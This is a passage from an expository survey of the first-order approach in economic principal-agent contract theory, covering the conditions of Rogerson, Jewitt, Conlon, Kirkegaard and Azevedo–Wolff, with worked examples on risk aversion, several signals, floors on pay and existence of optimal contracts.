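Whether returns diminish depends on the scale on which we measure effort. Stole offers a variant in which the exponent is 1/(1 − a) and a runs from 0 up to 1. Each additional unit of a adds more draws than the last. The variant has the monotone likelihood ratio property, but average output is 1/(2 − a), which rises at an increasing rate. The chance of exceeding some output levels must then also rise at an increasing rate, so the variant fails the convexity condition. For the theorem to apply, F and the disutility of effort must both be convex on the same scale. Rogerson measured effort by its disutility, so that c(a) = a and all the curvature is in F.

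### Effort added to noise

A normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation σ fails the convexity condition, although its score rises with output. Its second derivative is

F_aa(x|a) = (a − x) φ((x − a)/σ)/σ³,

where φ is the standard normal density. This is positive for outputs below a and negative for outputs above a. The chance of passing a given level therefore rises at an increasing rate until average output reaches that level, and at a decreasing rate afterwards.

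The same problem arises in any model where output is effort plus noise. If the noise has density g, then F_aa(x|a) = g′(x − a), so the condition requires a density that never falls, meaning that large strokes of good luck are at least as likely as small ones. Since probabilities must add up to one, such a density must drop to zero above some highest value, and the highest possible output therefore rises with effort. The standard model assumes that the range of outputs is the same for every action, so no distribution of this kind can satisfy the condition within that model.

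Measuring output by the number of successes does not help much. Suppose an agent makes two sales calls and each succeeds with probability a. The chance of at least one sale is 1 − (1 − a)², which is concave in a, but the chance of two sales is a², which is convex. A contract that pays only for two sales could therefore give him a reason to make no effort, even though his average number of sales rises in proportion to a.

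### A lottery between two technologies

Let G be a good distribution of output and B a bad one, with densities g and b, and let effort between 0 and 1 be the weight on the good one:

F(x|a) = a G(x) + (1 − a) B(x).

The agent's effort acts like the probability that output comes from the better of two technologies. F is linear in a, so F_aa = 0 and the convexity condition holds with equality. The score rises with output if g(x)/b(x) does.

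For this distribution, we can tell that the approach is valid without knowing the pay formula. The agent's expected utility from pay is a weighted average of his expected utility under each technology, so it is linear in a under any contract, even one in which pay sometimes falls as output rises. U is therefore concave if the disutility of effort is convex.

Suppose that output lies between 0 and 1, the good density is 2x and the bad one 2(1 − x). Let u(w) = 2√w and c(a) = a², let the outside utility be 7/4, and let the principal want an effort of 1/2. At this effort all outputs are equally likely and the score is 4x − 2. The pay formula makes √w equal to λ + μ(4x − 2). The participation constraint gives λ = 1, the zero-slope condition gives μ = 3/8, and the wage is

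w(x) = (1/4 + 3x/2)².

Under this contract, the agent's expected utility from effort a is 3/2 + a − a², which peaks only at a = 1/2. The average wage is 1.1875, compared with 1 if the principal could observe effort.

The weight on the good technology can also be a function p(a). The second derivative of F with respect to a is then p″(a)[G(x) − B(x)]. When the good technology makes high outputs more likely, G(x) is never larger than B(x), so the convexity condition holds exactly when p is concave. Any model with only two outcomes has this form. Kirkegaard's example with wages fails the condition because its p″(a) = 1 − 3a is positive for efforts below 1/3.

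### More distributions that pass

Until 2003, x^a was the only nontrivial example in the literature, as far as LiCalzi and Spaeter knew. They added two large families. A member of the first is

F(x|a) = x + (x − x²)/(a + 1).

This is again a lottery between two technologies, though it looks different. The first makes all outputs between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the second has distribution function 2x − x². The first is better, and its weight is a/(a + 1), a concave function of effort. The rest of the family can be broken down in a similar way.

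Their second family includes

F(x|a) = x exp(a(x − 1)),

which describes another kind of search. The agent always has one idea, effort brings a random number of further ideas (Poisson distributed with mean a), and output is the value of the best. All the densities in the first family, like those of x^a, either rise or fall throughout, whereas one usually expects middling outputs to be the most common. The second family allows for this. If we replace the factor x with 1.4x − 0.4x³, the density first rises and then falls, with its peak at an output of about 0.52 when a = 0.5 and about 0.85 when a = 1. LiCalzi and Spaeter conclude that the failure of most textbook distributions shows only that the two conditions are hard to satisfy together, not that they force the density into an odd shape.

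### How much the convexity condition excludes

Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that very few of the distributions in statistics textbooks satisfy the convexity condition. He replaced it with conditions that also restrict the agent's attitude to risk, and pointed out that Rogerson's theorem does not extend to a principal who observes several signals. The new families of distributions only partly answer his first objection, because someone modeling output as effort plus luck still cannot use the theorem.

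The theorem can be applied with little information about the agent. The principal does not need to know the agent's risk aversion, wealth or outside earnings. Utility must be separable in money and effort, and the disutility of effort must be convex, but otherwise the principal can check the conditions from the output distribution alone. The conditions also allow for a floor on pay. If a contract pays nothing up to some level of output and rises after that, pay still never falls as output increases, so the agent's expected utility remains concave in effort.

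This generality explains why the condition is so strong. Kirkegaard shows that, when effort is measured by its disutility, no weaker condition is enough if all we know about the contract is that pay never falls as output rises. Suppose that the chance of passing some output x is strictly convex in effort around a. If the principal pays a bonus for passing x, and sets it so that the slope of the agent's expected utility is zero at a, then a is a local minimum for the agent. To rule this out for every such bonus, the chance of passing each output must be concave in effort, which means that the distribution function must be convex in effort at every output.

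But she uses only the rising contract that solves the relaxed problem, and expected utility from pay may be concave in effort under that contract even if it is not under a bonus. In Holmström's repairman example, the machine's running time has an exponential distribution with mean a. F_aa is negative for running times above 2a, which occur about 13.5% of the time, so the example fails Rogerson's test. The first-order approach is still valid there, because the repairman's expected utility from pay is linear in effort under the best contract, though it would not be under a bonus for exceeding a long running time. So failing the test is not evidence that the approach gives a wrong answer.

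John Conlon, whom Azevedo and Wolff quote, argues that a condition guaranteeing concavity whatever the shape of the pay schedule must rule out many realistic situations. Managers often hold stock options, which pay nothing until the share price passes a threshold, and he thinks it natural to expect the first-order approach to fail under such pay.

Azevedo and Wolff's calculations partly support this. With normal output, logarithmic utility and a floor on pay, the first-order approach fails when the agent would accept a job worth slightly less than nothing to him, but it works at all the positive reservation wages they plot. A condition on the distribution of output alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to exclude the normal distribution altogether.

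## Jewitt's conditions and the case of several signals

The only fact Rogerson's theorem uses about the contract is that pay rises with output, so it has to cover every such contract. Jewitt saw that the pay formula, together with some knowledge of the agent's attitude to risk, often lets us show that the agent's utility from pay rises with output at a decreasing rate. This rules out a contract that consists of one large bonus for an outstanding result, so a weaker assumption about output is enough.

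### From the price of utility to utility

The pay formula determines 1/u′(w(x)), the price of utility at output x. Jewitt defined a function ω that turns this price into utility: ω(z) is the utility the agent gets from the wage at which 1/u′ equals z, or

ω(z) = u((u′)⁻¹(1/z)).

Under the relaxed contract, the agent's utility from pay at output x is therefore

v(x) = ω(λ + μ f_a(x|a)/f(x|a)).

For a risk-averse agent, ω always increases, because a higher price of utility goes with a higher wage. Its curvature depends on the utility function. If the agent has constant relative risk aversion with coefficient r, then 1/u′(w) is w^r and the wage is z^(1/r), which gives the third row of the table.

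| u(w) | 1/u′(w) | ω(z) | Is ω concave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| log w | w | log z | Yes |
| √w | 2√w | z/2 | Yes (a straight line) |
| w^(1−r)/(1−r) | w^r | z^((1−r)/r)/(1−r) | Only if r ≥ 1/2 |
| −exp(−αw) | exp(αw)/α | −1/(αz) | Yes |

The slope of ω in the third row is (1/r)z^((1−2r)/r). It falls as z rises if r is above 1/2, stays constant at 1/2, and rises if r is lower. Square-root utility is the borderline case. For a general utility function, the slope of ω is (u′)³/(−u″), and differentiating again shows that ω is concave exactly when

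−u‴/u″ ≤ 3(−u″/u′).

Economists call the left-hand ratio absolute prudence and the ratio in brackets absolute risk aversion. Azevedo and Wolff use the same inequality in their own theorem, as one of the two requirements of their condition of sufficient risk aversion. When relative risk aversion is constant, the other requirement is that its coefficient be above 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Jewitt's theorem for a single signal, with a risk-neutral principal, states that the first-order approach is valid under three conditions:

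- ω is concave.
- The score is an increasing and concave function of output.
- For every b, the integral of F(x|a) over all outputs up to b is a nonincreasing and convex function of effort.

The integral in the last condition is the agent's average shortfall from a target b, where the shortfall is b − x if output x is below b and zero otherwise. Jewitt's condition requires this average to be convex in effort for every target. Rogerson's condition instead requires this of the probability of missing each target. If b is above every possible output, the average shortfall is b minus mean output, so Jewitt's condition implies that mean output is concave in effort. Rogerson's condition implies Jewitt's because the integral adds up these probabilities, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

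The proof begins with Jewitt's covariance argument, which shows that μ is positive, so λ plus μ times the score is increasing and concave in output. Since v(x) is an increasing concave function of that sum, it is also increasing and concave in output. We can approximate any such v as closely as we like by a constant minus a sum of penalties, each proportional to the shortfall from some target. Each expected penalty is convex in effort, so the agent's expected utility from pay is concave in effort. Subtracting a convex cost of effort leaves U(a) concave, so the stationary point is a global maximum.

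Jewitt's 1988 article relied on an unpublished working paper by Jewitt and Kanbur for part of this proof. Conlon (2009) published the argument in *Supplement to "Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach"*. Kirkegaard notes that most textbooks prove Rogerson's theorem while criticising its assumptions, and repeats Conlon's observation that none even states Jewitt's theorem.

### Which distributions pass

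The shortfall condition holds whenever we can write output as a function of effort and luck that rises with effort at a constant or decreasing rate, whatever the luck. For example, an exponential variable with mean *a* equals *a* multiplied by a random number, and so does a gamma variable with a fixed shape. The score is linear in output for both, so both satisfy Jewitt's conditions on the distribution. This explains why the first-order approach worked for Holmström's repairman, who has square-root utility, even though his machine's running time fails Rogerson's test.

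The Poisson and binomial distributions pass as well. Consider again the agent who makes two sales calls, each successful with probability a. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are his utilities from pay after zero, one and two sales, the second derivative of his expected utility from pay is

2[(v₂ − v₁) − (v₁ − v₀)].

Under Jewitt's conditions, the second sale adds no more utility than the first, so this quantity is never positive. Rogerson's theorem also has to allow for a contract that pays only for two sales, which makes the quantity positive.

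Normally distributed output with mean a also satisfies the conditions on the score and the shortfall. But the score then has no lower limit, so the pay formula has no solution at very low outputs. Jung, Kim and Lee (2023) point out in *A Proxy-Contract Based Approach to the First-Order Approach in Agency Models* that the usual remedy, a floor on pay, makes the agent's utility flat at low outputs and rising at higher ones, which is not concave.

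Some cases that pass Rogerson's test fail Jewitt's. One example is the lottery between a good technology with density 2x and a bad one with density 2(1 − x), where the score is convex in output for any intended effort below 1/2. The first-order approach is still valid in this case because expected utility from pay is linear in effort under every contract.

### A single check on mean output

Jewitt's shortfall condition requires a separate check for every target b. Chade and Swinkels (2020), in *The no-upward-crossing condition, comparative statics, and the moral-hazard problem*, reduce these checks to one by adding an assumption that they find holds for every distribution economists commonly use. The assumption is that raising a low effort matters relatively more at low outputs, and raising a high effort matters relatively more at high outputs. Their example is how far a person can get on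 foot in half an hour. Turning a sedentary person into an occasional stroller does more to raise the chance of covering one mile, while turning a regular walker into a jogger does more to raise the chance of covering three.

To see how the assumption helps, write τ for c″(a)/c′(a). At any effort where the agent's utility has zero slope,

U″(a) = −∫ v′(x) [F_aa(x|a) − τF_a(x|a)] dx.

Under the assumption, the square bracket never goes from negative to positive as output rises. If it changes sign at all, it is positive at low outputs and negative at high ones. When v is increasing and concave, v′ gives more weight to the low outputs. So if the integral of the bracket is positive without the weights, it is also positive with them. Writing M(a) for mean output, this requires only that

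M″(a)/M′(a) < c″(a)/c′(a),

or in words, that mean output is less convex in effort than the cost. Every stationary point is then a strict local maximum, so there can be only one. Neither U nor mean output has to be concave, and the cost need not be convex, which suits tasks that become easier once the agent has got into them.

Chade and Swinkels also adapt a result of Jung and Kim to drop the requirement that the score be concave. In place of mean output, they use the average of the score function for the intended effort, computed as the agent's actual effort varies. This can help even when the score is concave. If F(x|a) is x raised to the power a², mean output is a²/(a² + 1), which is convex at low efforts. The score is a constant plus a multiple of log x, and the average of log x is −1/a², which is concave throughout. (The range of outputs has to be shifted slightly above zero to keep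 the score bounded.)

The extra assumption can fail when the output distribution is a mixture. In one of their examples, a student does not know whether a professor is lenient or harsh. Some work raises the chance of an A from a lenient professor but does not change the grade from a harsh one, who gives a B for full work and a C for anything less. Going from some work to full work therefore does relatively more to turn Cs into Bs, the reverse of the usual pattern.

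### Why a second signal causes trouble

A principal often sees signals other than output, such as customers' complaints or a supervisor's report. Holmström's 1979 paper showed when such signals are worth using, but assumed that the first-order approach was still valid. Jewitt objected that the Mirrlees–Rogerson conditions do not justify the approach when there are several signals.

With one signal, any rising contract is a collection of bonuses for passing various levels. With two signals, the principal might pay a bonus when both are high, when either is high, or when some weighted total is high. If the joint distribution function is convex in effort, the chance that at least one signal exceeds its level is concave in effort, but the chance that both exceed their levels need not be.

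Suppose two customers independently report whether they are satisfied, and each is satisfied with probability a, the agent's effort. The agent can choose any effort between 0.1 and 0.9, which lowers his utility by 12a. His utility from a wage w is 1.5w^(2/3), so his relative risk aversion is 1/3, and his outside utility is 0.75. The principal wants an effort of 1/2. Either report alone meets Rogerson's conditions, since its distribution is linear in effort. The middle column shows the solution to the relaxed problem when the principal uses both reports.

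| | Relaxed solution | Cheapest contract that works |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if neither customer is satisfied | 1 | 0.35 |
| Wage if one is satisfied | 8 | 9.55 |
| Wage if both are satisfied | 27 | 24.78 |
| Average wage at an effort of 1/2 | 11 | 11.06 |
| Agent's utility at an effort of 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| Agent's utility at an effort of 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The relaxed contract gives the agent utilities from pay of 1.5, 6 and 13.5 for zero, one and two satisfied customers, so the second satisfied customer is worth more to him than the first. His expected utility is 1.5 − 3a + 3a², which is lowest at the intended effort. To keep him from preferring a different effort, the principal has to make the two increases in utility equal. If the agent's relative risk aversion were at least 1/2, ω would be concave, the second increase would be no larger than the first, and the problem would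 not arise.

### Conditions for several signals

Sinclair-Desgagné (1994), in *The First-Order Approach to Multi-Signal Principal-Agent Problems*, extended Rogerson's theorem to several signals by strengthening its convexity condition. Like Rogerson, he restricted only the distribution, so the principal need not know how risk averse the agent is. Conlon (2009), in *Two New Conditions Supporting the First‐Order Approach to Multisignal Principal–Agent Problems*, weakened these assumptions. A set of signal values is increasing if raising any signal never moves a point out of the set. Conlon's concave increasing-set probability condition requires the probability that the signals fall in each such set to be concave in effort. When the score rises with every signal, the contract is a sum of bonuses, each paid when the signals fall in a given increasing set, and Rogerson's proof still works.

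The condition is hard to satisfy, and hard to check because there are so many increasing sets, though Conlon gives simpler tests that are sufficient. Even the two customers' reports violate it, since the probability that both are satisfied is a², which is convex. With 100 such customers, the chance that more than half are satisfied rises from about 2% at an effort of 0.4 to 97% at 0.6. Conlon explains that the principal can learn a great deal about effort from many signals together, and that even with one signal Rogerson's condition must fail once the signal becomes very accurate. If output is almost exactly equal to effort, the chance of passing a given level jumps from near zero to near one as effort reaches that level, and a concave function cannot rise so sharply in the middle of its range.

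Conlon therefore thought that Jewitt's approach might extend more flexibly. His second theorem treats each signal as a function of effort and luck, and requires every signal to be concave in effort for any given luck. If ω is concave, and the score is increasing and jointly concave in the signals, then the agent's utility is concave in effort for each draw of luck, and so is its average. Very accurate signals can meet the requirement, because a signal equal to effort plus a tiny error is still concave in effort.

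This requirement is stronger than Jewitt's shortfall condition, which Conlon could not extend to several signals. The natural extension would check the average shortfall of every weighted average of the signals, but those shortfalls cannot be combined to reproduce a contract in which the agent's utility equals the lower of two signals. Conlon constructed a distribution that passes all these checks and has the monotone likelihood ratio property, but the agent's expected utility from a contract of this type is not concave in effort. He left open whether another extension would work.

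Jung and Kim (2015), in *Information space conditions for the first-order approach in agency problems*, avoid the geometry of several signals. A risk-neutral principal's contract depends on the signals only through the score, which is a single number however many signals there are, so they place their conditions on the score's distribution. One version requires the score's distribution function to be convex in effort and needs no assumption about risk aversion. Another uses a weaker condition on the distribution but requires ω to be concave. Their results are more general than Conlon's and do not need the monotone likelihood ratio property. However, the score depends on which action the principal intends, so its distribution has to be worked out for each action. Chade and Swinkels add that, without the monotone likelihood ratio property, it is unclear which assumptions about the signals themselves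 would guarantee the conditions.

For two independent signals, Chade and Swinkels give simpler sufficient conditions. The first-order approach is valid if ω is concave and each signal separately has the monotone likelihood ratio property, meets their extra assumption, and has an average score less convex in effort than the cost.

### Kirkegaard's comparison of lotteries

Kirkegaard derives most of these theorems as he did Rogerson's, by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one. The real agent has no reason to deviate if, at each action, he would prefer the imaginary agent's odds to his own. This is a choice between lotteries, and economists and statisticians already have many results about such choices, known as stochastic dominance.

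One lottery first-order dominates another if everyone who prefers more to less would choose it. It second-order dominates if everyone who also dislikes risk would choose it, which is a weaker requirement on the lotteries because we assume more about the chooser's tastes. Similarly, the more we know about the shape of v(x), the less we need to assume about how effort changes output.

| What we know about the agent's utility from pay | Dominance order | What must hold | Theorem |
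|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with output | First-order | Chance of missing each target is convex in effort | Rogerson |
| Rises with output and is concave | Second-order | Average shortfall from each target is convex in effort | Jewitt |
| Rises with each of several signals | First-order, several signals | Chance of each increasing set is concave in effort | Conlon |
| Also, one signal matters less when another is high | Lower orthant | Joint distribution function is convex in effort | Kirkegaard |

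The last row describes two signals. With more than two, the mixed derivatives of utility must keep alternating in sign as signals are added, continuing the pattern of diminishing effects. Kirkegaard's earlier working paper extends the list to third- and higher-order dominance, and to contracts under which utility is convex in output.

The lower orthant condition is especially useful when the signals are independent, because the joint distribution function is then the product of the separate ones. If each signal satisfies Rogerson's conditions, each factor is positive, falls with effort and is convex, so the product is convex. The scores add up, so the pattern of diminishing effects depends only on ω. Logarithmic utility, exponential utility, and constant relative risk aversion of at least 1/2 all produce this pattern for any number of signals. The principal can therefore add independent signals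 without making the approach invalid, provided that the wage never hits a floor. One very accurate signal may violate the conditions that many weak signals satisfy, even if the weak signals are just as informative together.

This result makes it possible to calculate what another signal is worth. With u(w) = 2√w, the average wage needed to induce action a is

((U0 + c(a))/2)² + c′(a)²/(4V(a)),

where V(a) is the average of the squared score, which statisticians call Fisher information. For independent signals, V(a) is the sum of their separate values. In the earlier lottery example with an intended effort of 1/2, V is 4/3, and the formula gives the average wage of 1.1875 found before. A second independent signal with the same distribution doubles V and cuts the wage to about 1.094, compared with 1 if the principal could observe effort. The principal might also want a different effort once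 she has the new signal. Kirkegaard shows that this effort can be further from the first best than before, because the signal may reduce the cost of some efforts much more than others.

### When effort costs money

All the theorems so far assume that the agent's utility is u(w) − c(a). This does not suit a subcontractor who spends money on materials or safety, whose utility is better written as u(w − c(a)). Spending more leaves such an agent poorer at every output, which changes how he values the risk in the contract. Fagart and Fluet (2012), in *The First-Order Approach when the Cost of Effort is Money*, study this case. The pay formula becomes

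1/u′ = λ + μ [f_a(x|a)/f(x|a) + c′(a)R],

where u′ and the absolute risk aversion R both refer to the agent's income after the cost of effort. Since R may vary with pay, the score no longer determines the right-hand side on its own.

Rogerson's convexity condition is not enough here because of these effects of wealth. Fagart and Fluet instead consider the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, the worst fifth, and so on, and require each average to be concave in effort. Normally distributed returns meet this condition if their mean is concave in effort and their standard deviation is convex. For the contract problem, Fagart and Fluet apply the condition to the score and add restrictions on utility. Roughly, absolute prudence must be less than twice absolute risk aversion, where Jewitt allowed three times, and must not fall too fast as the agent gets richer. With constant relative risk aversion,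 the first restriction requires a coefficient above 1. Constant absolute risk aversion always satisfies both restrictions.

They also give an alternative that allows a floor on pay. It requires that the logarithm of F(x|a) be convex in effort, which is stronger than Rogerson's condition, and that the agent's absolute risk aversion not rise with wealth. The distribution x^a satisfies the convexity requirement because its logarithm is linear in a.

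### Conlon's doubt

Conlon did not think this work vindicated the first-order approach. In a passage that Azevedo and Wolff quote, he complains that Jewitt's conditions are tied to concave pay schedules, and stock options are not concave. Both Rogerson's condition and Conlon's own apply to any rising schedule, but he took this as a sign that they are "very restrictive, not that the first-order approach is widely applicable".

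His complaint about Jewitt's theorem needs qualifying, because the agent's utility from pay must be concave in output, but pay itself need not be. The repairman's wage rises at an increasing rate with the machine's running time, but his utility from it is a straight line, which counts as concave. An option fails the condition, because the agent's utility cannot be concave around the output at which the option starts to pay, however risk averse he is.

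The first-order approach can be valid even when the agent's expected utility is not concave in effort. Conlon expected the approach itself to fail under such pay because that concavity is missing. Jung and colleagues compare the relaxed contract with a "proxy" contract under which the intended effort is known to be the agent's best choice. If the relaxed contract gives him the same expected utility at that effort and less at every other, it also induces that effort, whether or not his expected utility is concave. Their conditions cover normally distributed output with a floor on pay. In Azevedo and Wolff's numerical examples, except those with Student's t noise, the approach fails only when the agent's outside utility is low.

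## Severe penalties, limits on punishment and the agent's outside option

A floor on pay creates a problem for Jewitt's theorem, but economists have a good reason to impose one. If output is normally distributed and punishment is unlimited, the principal has no best contract, because she can always get closer to the first best by using extreme but rare penalties. Mirrlees proved this in the same paper as his counterexample to the first-order approach.

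### Penalties that almost never fall due

Let output be normally distributed with mean a and a standard deviation of 1. The principal pays a constant wage unless output falls more than z below the intended mean, in which case the agent's utility from pay drops by P. If he works as intended, this threat costs him PΦ(−z) in expected utility. A little more effort lowers the chance of the penalty at the rate φ(z), so the threat adds Pφ(z) to the slope of his utility. His expected loss per unit of incentive is therefore

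Φ(−z)/φ(z),

which is roughly 1/z when z is large. The loss shrinks because the score at an output z below the mean is −z. The lower the output, the more its likelihood depends on effort, and the less often an agent who works has to suffer for it.

Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, the principal would pay him 100 if she could observe effort, and the marginal disutility of effort is 0.2. The table shows the penalty that makes the slope of the agent's expected utility zero at the intended effort. The average wage includes the compensation he needs for bearing the risk.

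| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the mean | Chance of the penalty | Expected loss per unit of incentive | Penalty in units of utility | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.42 | 3.7 | 106.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.24 | 1,494 | 104.8 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.16 | 33 million | 103.3 |

A cutoff 20 standard deviations below the mean would bring the average wage down to about 101. Only constant pay could bring it to exactly 100, and under constant pay the agent would choose the effort they disliked least. So for every contract that induces the intended effort, another induces it at a lower average wage, and no contract is optimal.

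The assumption that a best contract exists fails here, but the first-order approach does not cause the failure. When the cutoff lies below the average output of even the lowest effort, the chance of missing it is convex in effort, so the agent's expected utility has a single peak at the intended effort.

The abstract of Mirrlees's paper describes the result as one for "a model with bounded agent's utility". In the standard model this can only mean that utility is bounded above, because if it were also bounded below, P could not exceed the distance between the bounds, and the incentive Pφ(z) would vanish as the cutoff moved down. The example shows that the result does not require an upper bound, since logarithmic utility has none.

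Nobody could use such a contract. With logarithmic utility, a penalty of 1,494 means a wage of about 10⁻⁶⁴⁷, and the agent would have to care about the difference between that and a wage of 10⁻⁶⁴⁶. The principal would also have to know the probability of outputs she has never seen. If output collapsed one time in a thousand for reasons unrelated to effort, the penalty for the middle row would lower the agent's expected utility by about 1.5 units, about 30 times what the principal had allowed for, and he would refuse the job.

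### When a best contract exists

The normal distribution makes the problem severe because its score has no lower limit, but an optimal contract may not exist even when the score is bounded below. Swinkels and Moroni (2014), in *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem*, trace other failures to how utility falls to minus infinity. If utility does so at a finite level of wealth, as the logarithm does at zero, no optimal contract exists for some costs of effort, even where the first-order approach is valid.

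The earlier lottery between a good technology with density 2x and a bad one with density 2(1 − x) provides an example. At an effort of 1/2 the score is 4x − 2, which never falls below −2. With logarithmic utility, the pay formula gives the wage λ + μ(4x − 2), and for this to be positive at every output above zero, μ can be at most λ/2. At that limit the wage is 2λx, and the slope of the agent's expected utility from pay is

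∫ log(2λx) (4x − 2) dx = 1.

The formula therefore works if the marginal disutility of effort is at most 1. If the disutility is 2a², the marginal disutility at 1/2 is 2, and no wage schedule of this form provides enough incentive. The principal can supply the rest by punishing the agent ever more harshly at outputs ever closer to zero, where each unit of expected loss adds two units of incentive. As she does so, the average wage she pays falls towards 2.24 times the wage for observable effort but never reaches it. There is therefore still no optimal contract, even though the limit is far from the first best.

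Swinkels and Moroni also consider utility that falls to minus infinity only as wealth falls to minus infinity. An optimal contract then exists for every cost of effort if and only if the agent continues to dislike risk as his wealth falls without limit. If utility has a finite lower bound, an optimal contract always exists. A floor of zero on pay alone does not guarantee such a bound, because log utility is minus infinity at zero wealth. This is why the agent in Azevedo and Wolff's model has some wealth of his own.

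Even with a limit on punishment, it is not obvious that an optimal contract exists. For example, the nth contract in a sequence could pay 100 if the nth decimal place of output is even and nothing if it is odd. Pay stays between 0 and 100, but the sequence never settles on a wage for a typical output. If a sequence of better and better contracts behaved like this, it might not converge to an optimal contract. Holmström's 1979 paper excluded this possibility by restricting how much the wage could vary as output changed, which leaves open whether a contract that broke this restriction would do better.

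*Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, 2011) solves the problem by allowing a contract to attach a lottery to each output. The sequence above then has a limit, which pays 100 or nothing with equal probability whatever the output. In the standard model the principal does not end up using lotteries, because she can replace each one with the certain wage that gives a risk-averse agent the same utility. This leaves his incentives unchanged and costs her less.

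Their theorem rests on two economic assumptions. One is that the agent's utility and the principal's losses have lower bounds, which rules out Mirrlees's penalties. The other is that, as rewards raise the agent's utility without bound, their cost to the principal grows faster than that utility. This second assumption holds if the marginal utility of money tends to zero, and it prevents the principal from relying on ever larger and rarer rewards. The theorem requires neither the monotone likelihood ratio property nor the first-order approach, and it allows several signals and rewards other than money, such as a promotion.

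### How a floor makes giving up attractive

With a floor on pay, the relaxed contract is like an option whose strike is the lowest output that earns the agent more than the floor. The floor also protects an agent who does no work, since he avoids the effort and still receives at least the floor, however low output is.

An example shows when he will take advantage of this. Let output be exponentially distributed with mean a, let u(w) = 2√w and c(a) = a^1.5, and let pay be at least zero. The principal wants an effort of 1. The formula makes √w equal to μ(x − k) above a strike k, and the wage is zero below it. An agent who chooses effort a expects utility

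U(a) = 2μ a exp(−k/a) − a^1.5.

Setting the slope to zero at an effort of 1 gives 2μ(1 + k) exp(−k) = 1.5, so the agent's utility from the intended effort is 1.5/(1 + k) − 1. With almost no effort, his utility is very close to zero.

| Outside utility | Strike | Chance of being paid if he works | Average wage if he works | Utility if he works | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 or less | 1 | 37% | 0.76 | −0.25 | Gives up |
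| −0.1 | 0.67 | 51% | 0.79 | −0.1 | Gives up |
| 0 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.82 | 0 | Works |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.92 | 0.2 | Works |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 1.13 | 0.5 | Works |

When the agent has a poor outside option, the principal saves money by concentrating pay on high outputs. Under the resulting contract, he is better off doing nothing than working. A better outside option forces her to pay him more, and the cheapest way to do so is to lower the strike. This rewards work at ordinary outputs too, while doing nothing still earns him almost nothing. The first-order approach becomes valid once his outside utility reaches zero. At 0.2, his utility still has a second peak at almost no effort, but he doesn't choose it because it is lower.

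The example also settles an apparent conflict in the literature. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, remark that the approach is invalid if the agent has constant relative risk aversion and output is exponentially distributed. Yet the approach works for Holmström's repairman, which has both features. The bound on pay explains the conflict, since Ke and Ryan cite a 2008 article by Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels on bounded payments. Square-root utility has constant relative risk aversion, and the approach fails in the first two rows of the table but holds in the other three. The remark is therefore true for some outside utilities when pay has a floor, but not in general.

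### Azevedo and Wolff's theorem

Azevedo and Wolff prove that the pattern in the table is general. Under their conditions, the first-order approach is valid for a given intended action whenever the agent's outside utility is high enough. If the utility of money has an upper limit, "high enough" means sufficiently close to the highest outside utility a contract in the relaxed problem can match.

The September 2026 version reaches this conclusion for two kinds of utility function. In the first, the agent is sufficiently risk averse. His utility must satisfy Jewitt's limit on prudence, and his absolute risk aversion divided by his marginal utility of money must grow without limit as he gets richer. Constant absolute risk aversion meets both requirements, as does constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient above 1. The second is logarithmic utility. In both cases, the second derivative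 of the disutility of effort must stay above some positive number.

The main condition on output is that there must be a group of bad, low-score outputs whose likelihood f(x|a) is convex in effort at every effort the agent might choose. With normally distributed output, the likelihood of x is convex in effort when x is at least one standard deviation from the mean. If average output can range from $0 to $180,000 and the standard deviation is $50,000, every output below −$50,000 meets the condition.

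These bad outputs must also provide enough incentive, meaning that the agent would want to work harder than the principal intends if he received the floor at all of them and the highest possible utility everywhere else. Logarithmic utility always meets this requirement because it has no upper limit, but it needs to meet a different one, which compares the curvature of the output distribution with the curvature of the disutility of effort. That requirement is easier to meet when the score can fall further, and normal output satisfies it because its score has no lower limit.

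### Why the theorem holds

The proof shows that the agent's expected utility from the relaxed contract becomes concave in effort. Let v̂ be his utility from pay at an output with a score of zero. The likelihoods add up to one at every effort, so f_aa adds up to zero, and subtracting the constant v̂ from v(x) does not change the second derivative of his utility:

U″(a) = ∫ [v(x) − v̂] f_aa(x|a) dx − c″(a).

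As the outside utility rises, the principal must raise v̂, which widens the gap between v̂ and utility at the floor. Suppose the agent still received only the floor at all the bad outputs described above. Effort makes those outputs less likely, so the wide gap would give him a strong incentive to work. The other outputs could only add to this incentive, because he gets more than v̂ when the score is positive and less when it is negative. His total incentive would then exceed c′(a) at the intended action, which contradicts the zero-slope condition. The strike must therefore move down until it lies among the bad outputs.

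These outputs cannot add a positive amount to the integral for U″, because the agent gets less than v̂ at each of them and f_aa is positive or zero there. The kink at the strike would normally threaten concavity, but it now falls in a range where it does not.

At the remaining outputs the agent earns more than the floor, and his utility is a concave function of the score, with its steepest slope at the bottom of the range. Under the risk-aversion conditions, even that slope tends to zero as the outside utility rises, because the agent is paid so much that further differences in pay hardly matter to him. The contribution of these outputs to U″ therefore tends to a limit no greater than zero. With logarithmic utility the slope need not tend to zero, but the extra requirement keeps the contribution smaller than c″. In both cases −c″(a) dominates, so U″ is negative at every effort.

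The limit of this process has something in common with Mirrlees's penalties. A very well-paid agent has almost the same utility at most outputs, and much of his incentive comes from the small chance of a result so bad that his pay falls to the floor. As under Mirrlees's penalties, his utility has a single peak as effort varies because the chance of such a result is convex in effort. But the floor prevents the principal from making the penalty ever harsher and rarer.

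Azevedo and Wolff find that the agent's outside utility usually has to be much higher to make expected utility concave in effort than to make the first-order approach valid. This is because, as outside utility rises, the peak at the intended effort becomes higher than the one near zero effort long before the one near zero disappears.

### Normal output and logarithmic utility

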